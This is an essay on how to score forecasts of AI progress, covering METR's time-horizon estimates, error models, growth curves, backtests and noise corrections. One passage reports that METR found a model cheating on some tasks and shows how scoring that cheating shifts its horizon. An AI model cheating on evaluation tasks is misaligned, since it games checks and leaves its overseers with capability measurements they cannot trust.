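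Forecasters can instead choose the curve themselves. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gives most of its parameters as 80% intervals of a lognormal distribution, and the two ends of such an interval determine the whole curve. For instance, an interval from 2 to 8 months implies a median of 4 months and a standard deviation on the log scale of ln(8/2)/2.56, or 0.54. A scorer can apply the log score to this curve without adding any assumptions about its shape, so the forecaster is responsible if the tail is wrong.

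Cotra's forecast of time horizons shows how soon the choice of tail can matter. In January, her median for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and about 40 hours. A month later, in a second post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called these forecasts much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year if anyone could measure them. A two-piece lognormal fitted to her January percentiles gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours, while a power-law tail in which the chance of exceeding y hours is 8/y gives 8%. She didn't specify a full distribution, so her January forecast could mean that she had almost ruled out horizons above 100 hours or only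 that she thought them unlikely.

She also doubted that METR could create tasks long enough to measure such horizons. If METR could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, a scorer could adapt the method Taggart and colleagues use for events that have not happened yet. If the scorer had set the 16-hour limit in advance, the 24 and 40 would both count as 16 and add no penalty, so the score would test only Cotra's 20th percentile. Her total penalty would be 0.2 × (16 − 15) = 0.2 hours.

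Forecasts of dates often give the scorer even less information. AI Digest asked respondents for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines that could do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Suppose that at the start of 2025 someone put that date ten years away, and a scorer checks the forecast after three years. If the scorer assumes that the risk of the event is the same every year, the chance of it happening within three years is 1 − 0.5^(3/10), or 19%. If the risk instead grows in proportion to the time since the start of 2025, which may suit a steadily improving technology, the chance is 1 − 0.5^(9/100), or 6%. If the event has not happened after three years, the respondent's Brier score is 0.035 under the first assumption and 0.004 under the second. The censored pinball score requires neither assumption, but until the event happens it does not penalize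 any median later than the date of the check.

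## Scoring trend models of AI time horizons

METR estimates an AI system's time horizon from the system's successes and failures rather than observing it directly, and forecasters then extrapolate those estimates. A score for a horizon forecast therefore depends on error models introduced before the scorer makes any choices.

### METR's two steps

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times human experts on software tasks, or uses an estimate when it has no reliable timing. It then has an AI system attempt each task several times and fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes an expert time t, the predicted chance of success is

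p = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

To choose h and β, METR maximizes a sum over tasks, which METR set out in a note of March 2026:

Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

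S is the share of successful attempts at a task. The weight w is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. Apart from the weights, this is the log score for yes/no questions. Its error model treats attempts as independent, each with a probability of success that depends only on the task's length.

The next step is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, describes it as ordinary least squares:

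ln h = a + b × (release date) + error

The doubling time is (ln 2)/b. Least squares on logarithms matches lognormal errors that are independent and have the same spread for every system.

METR's intervals cast doubt on both assumptions. In a note of January 2026, METR put the usual uncertainty at a factor of about 2 in each direction, but its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In natural logarithms, those intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.62. If measurement error were the only source of scatter, Opus 4.5 should get about a third of the weight of a typical earlier system. The errors are also correlated, because the systems attempt much the same tasks.

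### Errors in the success curve

The assumption that each attempt is an independent coin toss fails badly. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each of six attempts had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

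In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same problem across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If attempts were independent, the fitted curves would imply that all of a system's attempts at a task agree about 60% of the time, but they agreed 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian call the independence assumption "certainly wrong", but point out that the curves may still be accurate, much as a normal likelihood can recover the right mean when errors are not normal. METR's confidence intervals don't rely on independence either, because METR resamples whole families of tasks, then tasks, then attempts.

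The log score itself causes a different problem, because it heavily penalizes failures on tasks where the curve predicts near-certain success. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on very short tasks and the system manages 90%, the expected penalty for the error is 0.37 nats per attempt, about 18 times the penalty for predicting 50% when the true rate is 60%. Under the Brier score, the two penalties are almost the same. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore make the logistic curve too shallow, which usually raises the 50% horizon of the most capable systems and lowers their 80% horizon.

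METR demonstrates this with Opus 4.6 in its March note. When METR changed the data so that the system succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled.

The note compares the standard curve with eleven alternatives, including curves with heavier tails, fits that minimize squared error, and one that caps the chance of success at 99.5%. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by about 2. METR then left out each family of tasks in turn and predicted it from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system did best on both the log score and squared error. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that the choice of curve mattered less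 on a set of mathematical problems, where a logistic curve and an exponential decay ranked AI systems in nearly the same order.

Nguyen and Fithian improved on the shared-slope curve by letting difficulty be any smooth, increasing function of human time. They scored the horizons directly with the elementary scores used in Murphy diagrams. For the 80% horizon, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon gets a penalty of 0.8, and a success on a longer task gets a penalty of 0.2. On held-out families, their two models had better average scores than the shared-slope curve for all 12 combinations of score and task weighting tested.

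Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems, so a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A straight line through log horizons treats those two rises as equal. Nguyen and Fithian did not use release dates in fitting their models, so their scores are not evidence for any particular growth curve.

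### Errors in the task times

The human times are noisy too. METR assumes that one expert's time is the task's true length multiplied by a lognormal error with a log-spread of 0.78, so 80% of times fall within a factor of about 2.7 of the true length. For tasks that nobody has timed successfully, METR uses a log-spread of 1.05, or a factor of about 3.8.

An unreviewed comparison of error models for the human timings suggests that the lognormal's tails are too thin. The leave-one-out log score, explained in the next subsection, was −1097.5 for a Student-t distribution, −1164.9 for a lognormal and −1219.3 for a Weibull, a common choice for survival times (higher is better). The logarithm of a Weibull variable always has its longer tail on the left, while the timings have theirs on the right. The Student-t is symmetric, so it also has the wrong shape, but its heavy tails allow for a few very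 slow or very fast experts.

Noise in the task times inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable systems, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This correction lowered the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. With the shared slope, it lowered the horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, so the two estimates nearly agreed. But the correction is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as METR thinks the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

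METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of this. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 40%.

A measure that uses no human times still needs an error model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine results on 38 benchmarks by giving each AI system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

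1/[1 + exp(−α(C − D))]

They fit this by least squares, which amounts to assuming normal noise with the same spread for every score. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same approach. One simple model built on the index assumes constant normal noise in each benchmark's scores and divides that noise by the slope of the curve relating score to capability to get the uncertainty in capability. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath then implies an index value of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

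The second margin is probably too wide, because scores vary less near 0% and 100% than near 50%. If the noise came only from luck on individual problems, its standard deviation at 95% would be 0.44 times its value at 50%, and the margin would be about 1.7.

### Four growth curves

Moss replaced METR's two steps with a single Bayesian item-response model, of the kind that educational testers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. In its standard form,

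p = 1/[1 + exp(−a(θ − b))]

where θ is the AI system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. In Moss's model, average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ability follows a growth curve over release dates. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, with a doubling time that Moss puts at 4.3 months.

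Moss tried four growth curves. Three of them give these average dates for reaching two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals:

| Growth curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

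The fourth curve levels off, and almost never reaches even one month.

The four curves fit the existing data about equally well. Moss compared them with a leave-one-out log score:

Σ ln p(yᵢ | all outcomes except yᵢ)

Each term in the score is the log probability that the model assigns to one outcome after being fitted to all the others, so a flexible curve can't raise its score by fitting the outcome it has to predict. The total scores differed by at most about 6 nats.

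Six nats would correspond to odds of about 400 to 1 if they came from a likelihood ratio between two fully specified models with independent outcomes. The leave-one-out score is weaker evidence, because each term comes from a model fitted to nearly all the data and because outcomes for the same system or task are related. The score can also vary a lot by chance. With 228 tasks and 15 systems, there are 3,420 combinations. If the difference between two curves' scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across combinations, the standard error of the total would be 5.8 nats even if the outcomes were independent.

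The score also tests the wrong kind of prediction. Leaving out one of GPT-5.2's results still leaves its results on more than 200 other tasks, which determine its ability fairly well under any growth curve. Suppose that two curves imply abilities 0.3 apart for this system, that systems typically scatter around a curve by 0.5, and that the other results measure ability to within 0.2. Combining the curve with the results leaves a difference of

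0.3 × 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.04

On a task where the system has a 50% chance of success, this changes the predicted probability by about one percentage point. A system that does not exist yet has no results, so the whole difference between the curves remains, and it grows with time.

One good measurement in late 2027 could provide more evidence about growth than all these held-out tasks. The quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, ten months before the linear curve does. At that point the linear curve, which doubles every 4.3 months, predicts a horizon a fifth as long, or about 33 hours if a month is 167 working hours. If errors are lognormal with a log-spread of 0.7, a measured horizon equal to either prediction would favour that curve by 2.6 nats, or 14 to 1.

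In the comments on Moss's post, a METR researcher suggested that data going back to 2019 would favour the linear curve and a slightly faster power law. After Moss added the earlier systems, the scores differed by at most about 3 points. However, a single smooth curve did not fit a visible bend in the data well. An unreviewed refit placed this bend in early 2024, but a bent line fit barely better than a straight one.

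METR defends the exponential trend because it fit systems from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejects a logistic trend, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion because a sigmoid had by far the lowest squared error among the growth curves it compared. But that test used the same data for fitting and evaluation, which favours flexible curves. The sigmoid's projections stay close to METR's until about July 2026. By then METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the measurements are too poor to choose between the two forecasts when they start to differ.

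### What an 80% horizon means

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The argument depends on the difference between two meanings of "80% success". A typical horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. A marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length.

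Suppose a system's odds of success on an average task are 120/t, where t is the task's length in minutes. Its typical 50% horizon is two hours, and its typical 80% horizon is 30 minutes, where the odds are 4 to 1. Now suppose half the tasks of each length are easy, with odds eight times as high, and half are hard, with odds one-eighth as high. On 30-minute tasks, the system succeeds on 97% of the easy ones and 33% of the hard ones, or 65% overall. The overall rate reaches 80% only at 9.6 minutes. At two hours, the system succeeds on 89% of easy tasks and 11% of hard ones, so the 50% horizon is two hours whether it is defined by the average task or by the overall rate.

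Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. He first took METR's figure for a typical horizon. A METR researcher replied that the method was closer to marginal, because the logistic curve is fitted to all attempts at tasks of a given length, both easy and hard. Moss accepted that METR's horizon was not typical but doubted that it was marginal, because METR never explicitly averages over differences in difficulty.

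A statistician who works with METR agreed with Moss's marginal definition but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the human times for real differences in difficulty. Many task lengths are estimates, and a task whose estimate is off by a factor of 3 looks unusually hard or easy for its length. The statistician's model handled timed and estimated tasks separately. Moss conceded that this could explain the gap, and wrote that 80% horizons currently depend heavily on prior assumptions.

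A scorer therefore has to specify which 80% horizon a forecast refers to. In the two-hour example, a 30-minute forecast is exactly right for one horizon and three times too high for the other.

### Holding out later systems

A backtest comes closer to real forecasting because it uses only data from before a certain date to fit each method. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) divided 38 language models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either an Elo rating based on people's preferences between answers or the combination of benchmark scores that captures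 most of the variation between models.

The table gives the root-mean-square error for models that were the best available when they came out, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Combined benchmark score | 0.105 | 0.082 |

In another test, the researchers used each later model's actual capability measure and predicted only its benchmark scores. The error with Elo ratings was 0.080 across all models, and release date was the worst of the four predictors. Release date looks poor in this test because it is compared with measurements of the models being predicted, which no forecaster would have.

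Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method with release dates to forecast that well-optimized agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench in January 2026. The best results counted in AI Digest's survey for the end of 2025 were 80.9% and 82%. The forecasts therefore missed by about 6 and 16 points. Their root-mean-square error of 12 points is not far from the 9.5 in the backtest, but two outcomes are too few to show whether the method works as well as the backtest suggested.

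*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) also gave each method only results from earlier periods. Methods that followed the trend over time predicted later benchmark results much better than an average of all past results did. In monthly data, every time-series method tested also beat simply repeating the latest value.

One weakness of backtests is that all the later systems share one history. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coin tosses. A hidden event with two equally likely outcomes makes every coin land heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. A forecaster who always says one half is perfectly calibrated and expects a log score of −0.69 per toss. A gambler who guesses the hidden outcome and forecasts accordingly expects −0.64 if right and −0.87 if wrong. If two gamblers guess opposite outcomes,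 one of them will almost certainly beat the calibrated forecaster over enough tosses.

If progress sped up during the test period, a curve that always predicts acceleration will score well on every benchmark and beat an average of several curves. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several separate test periods with different starting dates, but AI capability data cover only a few years, which leaves little room for them.

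A forecast interval can be narrow because it leaves out some sources of error. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability trend three years ahead and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They had estimated growth of 0.45 to 0.67 capability units a year, and each unit adds 3.69 to the natural logarithm of the horizon. After three years, the horizons implied by the low and high growth rates differ by a factor of exp(3 × 0.22 × 3.69), or about 11.4. The interval spans a factor of 11.5, so it seems to cover uncertainty in the past growth rate but not the chance that the rate will change or the scatter in the relationship between capability and horizon.

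### When the outcome is an estimate

The outcome may be unclear even after the forecast date has passed. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it had cheated on some tasks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

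Suppose that Ruth had forecast a lognormal distribution with a median of 16 hours and a log-spread of 0.7. On a scale of log-hours, her penalty relative to an outcome exactly at her median is

[ln(y/16)]²/(2 × 0.7²)

Omar's forecast has the same spread and a median of 60 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | Ruth's penalty in nats | Omar's penalty in nats | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 0.12 | 2.8 | Ruth by 2.7 |
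| Discarded | 71 hours | 2.3 | 0.03 | Omar by 2.2 |
| Success | Over 270 hours | At least 8.1 | At least 2.3 | Omar by at least 5.8 |

Ruth's forecast is either excellent or terrible, and the shape of her distribution has nothing to do with it.

Allowing for measurement error makes the leads smaller. If METR's intervals reflect normal errors on the log scale, the standard deviations are about 0.53 for the 11.3-hour estimate and 1.73 for the 71-hour estimate. This is rough because the intervals are lopsided. Widening both forecasts to include this error reduces Ruth's lead on the 11.3-hour estimate from 2.7 nats to 1.7 and Omar's lead on the 71-hour estimate from 2.2 to 0.3.

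The scorer could also have set the 16-hour limit in advance, as in the example with Cotra's forecast. Ruth gave a horizon above 16 hours a 50% chance and Omar gave it 97%, so Omar would lead by 0.66 nats whether the estimate was 71 hours or 270. But neither method determines whether cheating counts, which is part of the question the forecasters were answering, so a scorer who leaves that undecided until the results arrive can choose the winner.

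### Correcting the score for noise

If the question is about the true value and the scorer has only a noisy report of it, the scorer can correct the score. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, describe a correction that Ferro proposed in 2017. Let x be the true value and y the reported one. Ferro looks for a score that, averaged over the noise in y, equals the score the forecaster would have received for x. If y is x plus normal noise with standard deviation ω, the corrected log-score penalty for a normal forecast is

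ln σ + [(y − μ)² − ω²]/(2σ²) + ½ ln 2π

Noise adds ω² to the expected squared miss, so the formula subtracts it again.

In the original benchmark example, where the reported 50% has a measurement error of 3 points, Ferro's correction reduces Omar's lead over Ruth from 1.30 nats to 1.04, whereas widening the two forecasts reduced it to 0.40. The results differ because Ferro's score estimates the lead Omar would have if the true value were known, while scoring the widened forecasts measures how strongly the noisy report favours him.

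The correction works only if the scorer knows how large the noise is. Suppose that the true noise has a standard deviation of ω but the scorer subtracts v² instead of ω². If a forecaster believes that the true value has a standard deviation of s, their expected penalty is lowest when they report

σ² = s² + ω² − v²

With s = 4 and ω = 3, a scorer who ignores the noise encourages a forecast with a standard deviation of 5. Setting v to 4 encourages a standard deviation of 3, and setting it to 5 encourages complete certainty. Overestimating the noise can therefore distort forecasts more than ignoring it.

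Naveau and Bessac propose another correction, which averages the ordinary score over the possible true values given the report. It has the same expected value as Ferro's, and its variance is never larger. But it requires a distribution for the true value before the report arrives, which is what the forecasters disagree about. Omar's corrected lead is 1.83 nats if the scorer assumes that true results are normal with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10, but 0.99 nats if the assumed mean is 40.

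METR's confidence intervals are the obvious source for ω for time horizons, but they would probably make it too small. They cover the choice of tasks and luck on individual attempts, but not errors in the human times or the choice of success curve. The noise is roughly proportional to the horizon, so the scorer should apply the correction to the logarithm of the horizon.

Asking forecasters to predict METR's reported figure avoids the need for a correction, but they must then allow for changes in METR's method as well as its measurement errors. In March 2026, METR fixed a fitting mistake that had inflated some recent horizons, and the affected 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Forecasters could not have predicted this revision from the trend, even with a perfect understanding of AI progress.

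### Wrongly recorded answers

The same distinction applies to yes/no questions. Paleka and colleagues prove that a log score no longer rewards forecasters for reporting the true probability if some answers are recorded wrongly. Suppose that a share η of answers are flipped at random. If the true chance of "yes" is q, the chance that the record will show "yes" is

η + (1 − 2η)q

which is also the report with the best expected log score. With 5% of answers wrong and a true chance of 99%, the best report is about 94%. Someone who reports 99% loses an average of 0.057 nats. The log score remains proper for the recorded answer but not for the true one, and the same is true of the Brier score.

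Paleka and colleagues show that even a crude adjustment helps. If a share η of answers is wrong and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster improves their expected log score by keeping every forecast between 2η/(1 + 2η) and 1/(1 + 2η). With 5% of answers wrong, these limits are 9% and 91%. The gain is only about 0.005 nats per question, but it would be larger if more questions had probabilities close to 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for questions that an automated search tool had resolved.

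Ferro's condition gives a correction here as well. If L is the ordinary penalty for the recorded answer and L′ is the penalty for the opposite answer, the corrected penalty is

[(1 − η)L − ηL′]/(1 − 2η)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the penalty for the true answer. It requires η, and it assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be wrong. That assumption can fail, since a search tool might miss real events more often than it reports events that never happened. Paleka and colleagues did not try to derive a better scoring rule for noisy answers, because doing so would require a model of the noise, and the noise depends on how each set of questions was compiled.
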